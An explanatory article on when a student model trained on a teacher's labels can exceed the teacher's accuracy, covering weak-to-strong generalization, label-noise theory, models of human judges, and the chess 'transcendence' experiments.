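# When a student model can exceed its teacher's accuracy: the theories and the evidence

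## What does it mean for a student model to beat its teacher?

In machine learning, a student is a model that learns a task from the outputs of a teacher, which can be another model, a person or a group of people. Engineers train models this way when correct answers are expensive or unavailable, or when the teacher runs too slowly and they want a smaller substitute. The student sometimes ends up more accurate than its teacher, which is surprising because its training material includes the teacher's mistakes.

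One example is sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Each review has a correct label, its ground truth, which might come from the reviewer's star rating. A small language model, the teacher, labels several thousand reviews without their ratings. Its labels are called pseudolabels because they stand in for the correct ones and some of them are wrong. Training then adjusts the parameters of a second model, the student, so that its answers match the pseudolabels. The experimenter uses star ratings only after training, to score both models on new reviews.

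Both models have usually gone through pretraining, a long first phase in which a model learns general patterns from a very large collection of text or images. Fine-tuning is the shorter phase that follows, in which the model trains on labels for a particular task. Pretraining gives the student abilities that the teacher did not supply. For example, a large language model has already processed many opinions about films before it trains on any pseudolabels.

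The student here is a different model from its teacher, with its own parameters and often a different size and different pretraining. Retraining a model on its own outputs is a separate subject.

### Agreement, accuracy and the ceiling

Three easily confused quantities describe the outcome. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the student and teacher give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which a model's answer matches the ground truth. The ceiling is the accuracy the same student would reach if trained on correct labels.

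Training on pseudolabels rewards a student only for agreeing with its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) shows that this agreement can be unrelated to accuracy. Knowledge distillation is the usual name for training a student, typically a small model, to reproduce a large teacher's outputs. Hara and Hino analyse three simple neural networks, one of which defines the truth, while the other two are the teacher and the student. The truth depends partly on a hidden factor that the teacher lacks, and a single number sets the strength of that factor. They prove that this number has no effect on the student's training or on its distance from the teacher, but that the student's distance from the truth strictly increases with it. An engineer who monitored only the student's match with the teacher could not tell whether the teacher was nearly right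 or badly wrong.

The ceiling puts a gain in proportion. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper whose title has become the name of the phenomenon, studied students more capable than their teachers. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels to make the teacher, fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels to make the student, and fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to find the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student in this arrangement becomes more accurate than the teacher. Their score for it is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

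PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same procedure and score.

The student with the higher performance gap recovered (PGR) can be the less accurate one, as happened in one of the smaller experiments by Burns and colleagues. Their teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6% on a standard set of photographs. A student built on a much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points available, a PGR of 41.5%. A student built on a weaker vision model reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but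 it reached only 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was 57.8%. PGR measures how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's accuracy with correct labels is closed by training on the teacher's labels, so it is a poor guide to which of two students to use.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that PGR also barely distinguishes between students when errors are small. If the teacher's error is 0.01 and the ceiling's is 0, a student with an error of 0.001 has a PGR of 90%, and a student with a tenth of that error, 0.0001, has a PGR of 99%.

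### Counting corrected and introduced errors

A perfect copy of the teacher would have 100% agreement with it, the same accuracy and a PGR of zero. To be more accurate than its teacher, a student must therefore disagree with it, and must correct more of the teacher's errors than it introduces of its own.

Suppose the teacher labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly. The student keeps 95% of these correct labels, or 76, and gets the other four wrong. It corrects 40% of the teacher's 20 errors, or eight, and repeats the other 12. The student therefore labels 84 reviews correctly, four more than the teacher.

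| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Teacher wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The student scores 84%, four points above its teacher. The two models agree on 88 reviews, 76 of which both get right and 12 of which both get wrong. So a student can agree with its teacher more often than with the correct answers and still score higher than the teacher.

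The general condition follows from the same table. Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, *k* the share of the teacher's right answers that the student keeps, and *c* the share of the teacher's wrong answers that it corrects. The student's accuracy is *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*. This exceeds *a* exactly when

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *k*),

which is to say when the corrected errors outnumber the introduced ones. If the student spoils any right answers at all, the condition becomes *c*/(1 − *k*) > *a*/(1 − *a*). In the example the student corrects errors at eight times the rate at which it spoils right answers (40% against 5%), and an 80% teacher requires only a factor of four. A 60% teacher requires a factor of 1.5, and a 95% teacher requires 19. Against the 95% teacher, a student that still spoiled 5% of the right answers would have to correct more than 95% of the wrong ones. Accurate teachers are hard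 to beat for this reason alone.

With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, so the student is more accurate than the teacher if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. In the example, the student is right in eight of the 12 disagreements. With more than two classes, the models can also disagree when both are wrong. These cases lower agreement but don't change the difference in accuracy.

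The rate at which a student agrees with its teacher isn't enough to show which is more accurate. If the teacher is 80% accurate and the student agrees with it 88% of the time, the student's accuracy on a two-class task could be anywhere from 68% to 92%. If agreement exceeds the teacher's accuracy, the student must be repeating some of the teacher's errors, because the teacher's correct answers are too few to account for all the matches. If a two-class student's accuracy exceeds its agreement, it must be correcting more than half of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues got student accuracy above agreement in a handful of settings, using a modified training objective.

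An experimenter can measure disagreement between student and teacher without the ground truth. Theorists often use a version of it called misfit, which is how far the trained student's predictions differ from the teacher's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least the size of their disagreement. The proof concerns distances between output distributions, not counts of right answers. In a two-class count, a gain of that size would require the student to be right every time the two disagreed, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions and the choice of measure.

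### Random errors, systematic errors and inductive bias

How many of its teacher's errors a student corrects depends first on whether they are random or systematic. A random error, also called label noise, is a wrong label that nothing in the input predicts, such as one made by an annotator who accidentally hits the wrong key. A systematic error is a wrong label that the teacher regularly gives to inputs of a certain kind. For example, a teacher that misses sarcasm will label mocking reviews as favourable.

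Two teachers can make the same number of mistakes but differ greatly in how well a student can learn from them. The mistyped labels follow no rule, so the student can learn little from them except noise. The mislabelled sarcastic reviews do follow a rule, and training the student to agree with the teacher rewards learning it. When Burns and colleagues compared artificial teachers of equal accuracy, the students' gains varied widely with the pattern of the errors. The missing factor in Hara and Hino's model is a severe systematic fault, because it never enters the teacher's labels and averaging over them cannot restore it.

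Whether a teacher's errors are systematic or random depends partly on the student, because a pattern that the student cannot represent is effectively random to it.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner learn some patterns rather than others that fit its training data equally well. Many rules can fit the same finite set of pseudolabels. If the training reviews contain no sarcasm, for example, a rule based on the reviewer's opinion and a rule based on the number of admiring words might fit equally well, but they would label a sarcastic test review differently. The student's architecture, training procedure and pretraining determine which rule it applies to that review. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a Chinese-speaking student who learns to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names from a teacher who speaks no Chinese, and who can end up pronouncing them better than the teacher.

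### From checkers to language models

Researchers most readily cite a checkers program as the precedent. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

Samuel gave the program the rules and aim of the game and a list of features of a board position that might matter, but not how much each one mattered. The program scored positions by a weighted sum of some of these features. It looked several moves ahead, assuming each side would choose its best move, and compared its first score for a position with the score that the look-ahead produced. Where the two differed, it adjusted the weights. It practised against a second version of itself, which kept its weights fixed during a game and took the first version's weights if the first version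 won. Samuel declined to add standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play. The improvement came from search and the rules of the game rather than from copying Samuel, so the case is a precedent for a student beating its teacher, but much less so for learning by imitation.

Outplaying Samuel did not require an especially high standard of play, and was evidently much easier than outplaying an expert. Samuel's own paper describes the program as "a better-than-average player" by the end of a first series of 28 games. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a University of Alberta page reproducing an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, traces how the program's reputation outgrew its play. In 1962 the program won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players, although his tournament results did not support the claim. Nealey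 won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

A closer precedent is behavioural cloning, in which a program derives a controller from recordings of a skilled person's actions. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a set flight plan 30 times in a simulator. A learning program turned the flight logs into decision trees, which served as autopilots. The logs contained many spurious actions, some from inconsistency and some from corrections after a lapse of attention. Pruning the trees apparently removed the effects of these actions, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Each autopilot learned from only one pilot, so pooling the pilots' skills cannot explain the result.

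Researchers called this the clean-up effect. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) defines it as a clone surpassing its original, and reports that it had occurred occasionally in every domain studied until then, including piloting, crane control and balancing a pole on a cart. He adds that the methods of the time did not guarantee a working clone. Hara and Hino trace their own approach to theoretical models from 2006 in which a student could come closer to the truth than the imperfect teacher it observed, provided the experimenter chose a suitable learning rate.

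Training on pseudolabels later became widespread, mostly with students no more capable than their teachers. In the earlier exceptions that Burns and colleagues discuss, the students started from random parameters and also had access to correct labels. In the 2023 experiments, the students were pretrained and saw only their teachers' labels. The gap in computing power between teacher and student was often enormous, and the students outscored their teachers in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues ran these experiments because they worried that people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and researchers can study a version of that problem now by having a weak model teach a strong one.

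Researchers have proposed several sources for such gains. If the teacher's errors are random, a student that fits many labels can average them out. If the labels come from many experts with different weaknesses, the most common answer can be right even when individual experts are wrong. A student's inductive bias can make a systematic error harder to learn than the truth. A larger student can do better even without better pretraining, if training ends before it has fully fitted the teacher's outputs (early stopping). An external check, such as a software test or a proof verifier, can reject wrong outputs before the student trains on them. Samuel's checkers program is closest to this last case, because the rules of the game determine who has won. An objection to the whole idea, from information theory, is that a student that only imitates its teacher cannot get more information out of the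 labels than the teacher put in.

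## How accurate can a student become when the teacher's errors are random?

If a teacher's errors are random, a student can in principle become perfectly accurate, even when the teacher is wrong most of the time. With a less accurate teacher, the student needs more labels, but it can still reach the same accuracy as long as the right label remains more likely than any particular wrong one.

### Why random errors leave the best answer unchanged

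Suppose a task has *K* classes and the teacher mislabels a share η of the inputs. Because the errors are random, η is the same for every kind of input. Suppose also that the errors fall evenly on the *K* − 1 wrong classes. An input then gets its correct label with probability 1 − η, and any particular wrong label with probability η/(*K* − 1). The correct label is the most probable one as long as

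1 − η > η/(*K* − 1), or equivalently η < (*K* − 1)/*K*.

The threshold error rate is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, because with ten classes the errors are spread across nine wrong labels. A ten-class teacher that is wrong 80% of the time still gives the correct label to 20% of inputs, and each wrong label to just under 9%.

Training rewards agreement with the teacher, so it matters whether the student that agrees most is also the most accurate. Take two classes, and let *d* be the student's error rate against the ground truth. The models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

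*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η).

If the teacher's error rate η is below one half, a student's expected disagreement with the teacher's labels is smallest when the student's own error rate *d* is zero. A perfect student of an 80% accurate teacher therefore agrees with about 80% of the teacher's labels on new inputs, and no other student can expect to agree with more. Each percentage point of student error lowers the expected agreement by 0.6 percentage points.

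In practice each input usually has only one label, so the student has to average the labels of similar inputs. The *k*-nearest-neighbours method does this by giving a new input the most common label among the *k* training inputs most like it. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher labels 80% of inputs correctly, and the neighbours all belong to the same true class as the new input. With one neighbour the student is 80% accurate, like its teacher. With five neighbours it is 94% accurate, and with 15 it is 99.6% accurate.

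Neural networks seem to do something similar. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) studied convolutional networks, the standard design for classifying images at the time. The probability a trained network gave to each class tended to match that class's share of the labels on the training images closest to the test image. Drory and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy of nearest neighbours at a given noise level, and the networks' accuracy on three image collections roughly followed it. They offer the formula only as a first approximation for networks.

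### The price in data

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many labels are enough. Their learner has *N* candidate rules for a two-class task, one of which is correct. Each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others and of the input, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error of at most ε if the number of labels is at least

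*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The proof uses the disagreement formula above. A rule with an error greater than ε disagrees with the labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). In a small sample, a bad rule can still match the labels better than the correct rule by chance. The random error in an observed rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels. The logarithm accounts for the chance that any one of the *N* rules matches the labels well by chance, and it grows so slowly that a large increase in the number of rules only slightly increases the number of labels needed.

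As an example, take a million candidate rules, a permitted error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure.

| Teacher's error rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,501 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 9,725 |
| 40% | 25 | 87,522 |
| 45% | 100 | 350,088 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 8,752,195 |

About 87,500 labels from a teacher that is 60% accurate are enough to train a student that is at least 90% accurate, and more labels would bring the student arbitrarily close to 100%. The totals are higher than necessary. When every label is correct, a simpler argument shows that 169 are enough in this example. Angluin and Laird also report that Laird later found a tighter bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The useful part is the factor in the middle column, which grows without limit as η approaches one half.

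The learner doesn't need to know η beforehand. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η, and every worse rule disagrees more often, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of the teacher's error rate. Someone with no ground truth could estimate a teacher's accuracy this way, provided that the errors were random and one of the candidate rules was correct.

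Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find the best rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is intractable in general, even when each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. For one family of logical formulas, they give an efficient method that does not require finding that rule.

These results depend on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with one in which an adversary chooses some of the examples and their labels. For a very wide range of tasks, no algorithm can guarantee an error as low as ε once the adversary controls a share ε of the examples. If the adversary controls 20% of them, for instance, no algorithm can guarantee even 80% accuracy on these tasks, whereas a student can approach perfect accuracy when 20% of the labels are wrong at random.

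### Handwritten digits with mostly wrong labels

The classic demonstration with a neural network comes from Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They simulated a teacher by changing each correct label, with a fixed probability, to one of the other nine digits. They did this once, before training, so the network had to learn from similarities between different images. If they had drawn new errors each time the network saw an image, it could have averaged out the errors for each image separately.

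The experimenters trained a small network on 50,000 of the images and used the other 10,000 to tune it. Its error rate on the test images was 1.01% when every training label was correct, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. In the last case, a teacher with 20% accuracy produced a student with almost 92% accuracy, a PGR of 91%. With even less reliable teachers, the network's error eventually rose very steeply, as the 90% threshold would suggest.

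Guan and colleagues also estimated how many clean labels the noisy ones were worth. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If ten digits are equally common, a correct label supplies ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A label that is correct 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, supplies

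ln 10 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/9) ≈ 0.044 nats.

By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels should be equivalent to 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,148 clean ones. In the experiment, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. The prediction may be closer than it looks, because the network trained on only 50,000 noisy labels, for which the formula gives about 960. However, this is a single comparison on an easy task.

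The formula implies that it takes about 52 of these labels to replace one clean label, but only about 4.5 when half the labels are wrong. It also agrees reasonably well with Angluin and Laird's bound. For two classes and a 40% error rate, mutual information implies that it takes 34 noisy labels to replace one clean label, while the bound gives a factor of 25. As the error rate η approaches 50%, both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

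### Models of human judges

Human teachers make random errors too, because they are inconsistent. Guan and colleagues mention that when an expert graded the same photograph of a retina twice, the grades matched in only 70.7% of cases. Decades earlier, psychologists had found that a simple model of a person's judgements could be more accurate than the person, and they suspected this was because the model removed the person's inconsistency.

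The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 profiles from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores in a profile. The regression never used the patients' actual diagnoses, so the psychologist was the teacher and the regression was the student.

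Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with the actual diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases, or 86%. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

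The improvement was consistent but small. A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46, so the typical model closed only about a sixth of the gap between the psychologists and that regression. The gain was small because replacing a psychologist with a linear model removes inconsistency but also removes any valid judgement that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a correct reading of how two scores interact. In Goldberg's formula for the difference, with the average values from his study, the first effect added about 0.07 to the correlation and the second subtracted about 0.05.

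The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of that average correlated at 0.33. This would be expected if modelling works by removing random error, because averaging over many people had already removed most of it. Modelling could remove little more, and it still lost some valid judgement.

Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment that trained people to judge objects by size, shape and colour, using a deliberately non-linear rule. By the end, one person's judgements correlated at 0.84 with the correct answers. A linear model of those judgements correlated at 0.89, even though a linear model could not represent the rule exactly.

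Later work suggests that such gains are common and modest. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that modelling a judge, which psychologists called "bootstrapping", brings a slight improvement under almost any realistic conditions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of the research, reports that many studies found the models' predictions similar to the experts' own, and that three studies found that the models improved production decisions in companies.

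Consistency may explain only part of the gain in Goldberg's study. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges, as long as each weight has the right sign. If so, some of the gain came from the linear form, which suited the task, and would have appeared whichever psychologist supplied the weights. The gain would then be an effect of the student's inductive bias as well as of averaging.

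Whichever explanation is right, a model of a judge keeps the judge's systematic errors. If a psychologist always gives too much weight to one score, a regression fitted to the psychologist's judgments will also give it too much weight.

### Errors concentrated in one class or region

The threshold of (*K* − 1)/*K* assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. If a teacher confuses each digit with only one other digit, the threshold drops to 50% however many classes there are. When Drory and colleagues switched labels in fixed pairs, the networks' accuracy stayed high until close to 50% noise and then collapsed, as the networks began to learn the wrong label of each pair.

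When they instead replaced labels with random ones, accuracy did not fall noticeably until they had replaced nearly 90%. With ten classes, about a tenth of the random labels were correct by chance, so about 81% of all the labels were wrong. The result is close to the MNIST case with 80% wrong labels, where the student still classified almost 92% of the test images correctly.

Errors concentrated on certain kinds of input do more damage than errors concentrated in certain classes. The correct label has to be the most probable one for each kind of input, and a low average error rate does not ensure this. Angluin and Laird give an example in which a teacher mislabels 60% of a kind of input that makes up a tenth of the total, and 48% of everything else. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the teacher's average error rate, but a rule that gets every input of the rarer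 kind wrong disagrees with only 47.2%. A student that minimises disagreements will choose the wrong rule, and more data will make that choice more certain.

In general, a flexible student with unlimited data learns the teacher's most frequent label for each kind of input. Its accuracy is therefore the share of inputs for which that label is correct, and this can be lower than the teacher's accuracy. For example, if a tenth of film reviews are sarcastic, and a teacher mislabels 60% of these and 2% of the others, the teacher is 92.2% accurate. The student gets every sarcastic review wrong and all the others right, so it is 90% accurate. If the teacher mislabelled only 40% of the sarcastic reviews, the student would be 100% accurate.

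Drory and colleagues tested an extreme case of clustered errors on MNIST. Within each digit, they grouped similar images into clusters, chose one cluster, and gave every image in it the same wrong label. With 20% of the labels wrong in this way, the network was about 80% accurate, the same as its labels. With 20% of the labels wrong at random, it was close to 100% accurate. They compare the clustered errors to those of an annotator who labels every poodle a cat.

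This test was unusually hard for the student. Drory and colleagues found their clusters using the internal features of a network already trained on the task with correct labels, so the wrong labels followed divisions that such a network represents easily. A real teacher's mistakes may follow patterns that are harder for its student to learn.

### Memorising the wrong labels

Even random errors can harm a student that fits its training labels too closely. Angluin and Laird's bound assumes a fixed list of rules and enough labels to choose between them. A large neural network can represent so many rules that one will match every training label, including the wrong ones. Like the nearest-neighbours method with a single neighbour, the network can then repeat individual errors instead of outvoting them.

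The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set whatever the share of wrong labels, and then did badly on new inputs. The usual methods for reducing overfitting help, but not enough. In an example with 100 image classes and 40% random label errors, a network trained with several of these methods together was still clearly less accurate than one trained on clean labels.

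The two demonstrations on MNIST avoided much of this problem. Guan and colleagues used a very simple network and tuned it on images kept out of training. Drory and colleagues used early stopping, which they note was especially important because a network trained for longer might memorise wrong labels. These results show what a student can do when its training limits memorisation. A larger network trained on the same labels without early stopping could do much worse.

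Song and colleagues report that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. If these errors were random and evenly spread, every rate in that range would be below the threshold, even for two classes. But real errors often depend on the input, because some inputs are harder to label than others. Most training methods available at the time of the survey assumed that errors were independent of the input, since input-dependent errors are much harder to model.

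### Teachers that are fixed models

When the teacher is a trained model that always gives the same answer to the same input, its error rate on any single input is either 0% or 100%, and asking it again gives no new information. The rule that best fits unlimited labels from such a teacher is the teacher's own rule, including its mistakes.

Sampling the teacher's answers at random, as users of language models often do, makes some of its errors random. Averaging over many samples then recovers the teacher's most probable answer, which is still wrong on questions that the teacher gets wrong more often than right.

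A student can still average over a fixed teacher's errors if those errors are scattered among similar inputs that the teacher labels correctly. Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, found signs of this in a task where models worked out the grammatical structure of sentences. The main teacher was Codex, a 175-billion-parameter language model that worked from a few dozen human-labelled examples. The student, T5-base, had 220 million parameters and trained only on the teacher's output. Zhao scored both by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a predicted structure matches the correct one.

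Partway through training, Zhao ranked the training sentences by how closely the student's answers matched the teacher's. The student had fitted the teacher's better labels more closely than its worse ones. Earlier researchers had seen the same order of learning with randomly corrupted labels, but here the errors came from a model. For some sentences, the student's answer was already better than the teacher's label, and further training would push the student towards that worse label.

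A likely reason is that correct analyses of different sentences follow the same grammar, so learning one makes the others easier to learn, while many of the teacher's mistakes fit no pattern that the student picks up quickly. Those mistakes have causes inside the teacher, but for the student they are much like noise. Zhao's experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that most of the teacher's bad labels were on sentences that were also harder for the student.

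When the teacher had 50 human-labelled examples, the student, T5-base, scored 77.21 on a standard collection of parsed English sentences, and the teacher scored 74.51. On a collection of biomedical articles, the student scored 65.58 and the teacher 62.27. T5-base produced nothing usable when it trained on the 50 human labels alone, so it depended on the teacher to learn the task.

Zhao then used the order of learning to clean the labels. He kept those that the student had fitted best, trained a second model on them, and used that model to relabel the remaining sentences for a final student. This raised the scores to 78.64 and 68.98. Discarding the poorly fitted labels without relabelling those sentences gave 78.13 and 68.24, which was also better than training on all the labels. The method would fail against an error like the mislabelled poodles, because a student fits a consistent mistake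 as readily as a correct label.

When the teacher had 250 human examples instead of 50, the ordinary student's lead fell from 2.7 points to 0.9 on the standard collection and from 3.3 to 2.3 on the biomedical one.

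## How can a model that imitates many experts outperform each of them?

A model that imitates many experts can outperform all of them if it gives the answer they most often agree on, if it learns whom to follow on which subject, or if it combines facts that different experts know. But if every expert contributes equally on every subject, a model that reproduces their answers in the original proportions cannot beat the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved this limit, showed how choosing the most common answer overcomes it, and tested the idea on chess. The paper defines transcendence as a student outperforming the best of the experts who produced its training data.

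### Why an exact copy cannot beat the best expert

Suppose there are *k* experts. Given an input *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* produces the output *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). One expert, picked at random, answers each training input. The training data then follow the mixture of the experts' distributions,

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)] / *k*.

A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) measures how good an output is. It could be 1 for the best move in a position and 0 for any other move. An expert's score, *R*(*f*ᵢ), is its average reward over the test inputs.

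Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a student that can represent any distribution, so the student learns *f̄* exactly. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. On any input, the student's expected reward is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs, each multiplied by its probability under *f̄*.
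2. Each of those probabilities is an average over the experts, so the student's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards.
3. The same is true after averaging over all the test inputs, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

In symbols,

*R*(*f̄*) = [*R*(*f*₁) + … + *R*(*f*ₖ)] / *k* ≤ the highest *R*(*f*ᵢ).

Three experts who score 50%, 60% and 70% therefore produce a student that scores 60%. The student ties with the best expert only if all the experts are equally good. More data or a larger network would not help, because the proof already assumes that the student has as much data and as large a network as it could use.

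### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

A language model calculates a probability for every possible output and then draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, adjusts these probabilities before the draw. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 doesn't change the probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier outputs, and in the limit as τ approaches 0, the model always gives the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their theorems, but it has the same limit.

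Suppose an expert plays the best move 70% of the time and each of three other moves 10% of the time. A student that has learned these probabilities exactly plays the best move 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% of the time at 0.5, and every time if it always picks the most probable move. The student's training is the same in each case, so the differences come only from how its moves are sampled.

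Zhang and colleagues prove that if the student's most probable answers score higher than the best expert, its answers at every temperature below some threshold also score higher. The student's score approaches that of its most probable answers as the temperature falls. They then give two cases in which the most probable answers are certain to score higher than the best expert.

In the simpler case, a single expert makes random mistakes. The expert picks one of the available outputs at random with probability ρ, and otherwise gives the best one. As with random label errors, the best output is still the most probable for any ρ below 1. The 70% expert is an example, with four possible moves and ρ = 0.4.

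The other case has several experts, each of whom answers questions in one speciality perfectly and guesses on the rest. With ten such experts, four possible answers and equal numbers of questions from each speciality, every expert scores 32.5%. In the mixture of their answers to any question, the right answer has a probability of 32.5% and each wrong one 22.5%. A student that reproduces this mixture exactly also scores 32.5%, but one that always takes the most probable answer scores 100%. The student can outperform every expert only if the test includes questions from at least two specialities, because the relevant expert is already perfect on a single speciality.

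Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, but the winning answer only needs more probability than any other, and each expert can split its vote among several answers. Suppose one expert plays the best move 45% of the time and a particular wrong move 55% of the time, and a second expert does the same with a different wrong move. An equal mixture of the two gives the best move 45% and each wrong move 27.5%. At low temperature, a student trained on both experts can therefore be right every time, while a student trained on only one would always be wrong.

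### When most experts share a mistake

Taking the most probable move makes the result worse wherever most experts make the same mistake. Suppose that in some positions, six out of ten experts always play a tempting wrong move and the other four always play the best move. A student that samples from the mixture plays the best move 40% of the time in these positions, while a student that takes the most probable move never plays it.

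The second student is still better overall only if such positions are rare enough. Suppose they make up a share *s* of all positions, and in the others every expert plays the best move 70% of the time and spreads the other 30% over different moves. The average expert then plays the best move in a share 0.7 − 0.3*s* of all positions, each of the four best experts in 0.7 + 0.3*s*, and the student in 1 − *s*. The student therefore beats the average expert if *s* is below about 43%, but beats the best four only if *s* is below about 23%.

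Adding more experts with the same weakness does not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its chance of reaching a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a committee of *n* is worth, in terms of how steady its vote share is. If the correlation between members' votes is γ, the number is

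*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ),

which never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Language models' errors can be much more correlated than this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in Fermi estimation (making rough estimates of quantities). At that level, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the correlation, because they would make every model appear wrong in the same direction.

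*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

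These studies compared or combined the answers of trained models and did not train students on them. But a student that learned the mixture of those answers and always gave the most probable one would give much the same answers as a vote among the models, so it should have the same weakness.

### Chess models trained on weaker players

Zhang and colleagues chose chess for their main experiment because ratings provide a standard measure of skill. They took human games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained 50-million-parameter transformers, the standard type of network for language models, to predict the text of the games one character at a time. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300, and a third on players rated up to 1500. The training text contained only the moves and results, not the ratings, the rules or the board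 positions. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

Each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These are large gains, given that a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to score about 91% of the points. These two models exceeded their training limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

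The comparison with human players is somewhat indirect because the researchers estimated the strength of the Stockfish levels from games against other programs on Lichess. These estimates have a margin of error of 45 to 59 points, which is too small to account for a gain of several hundred points.

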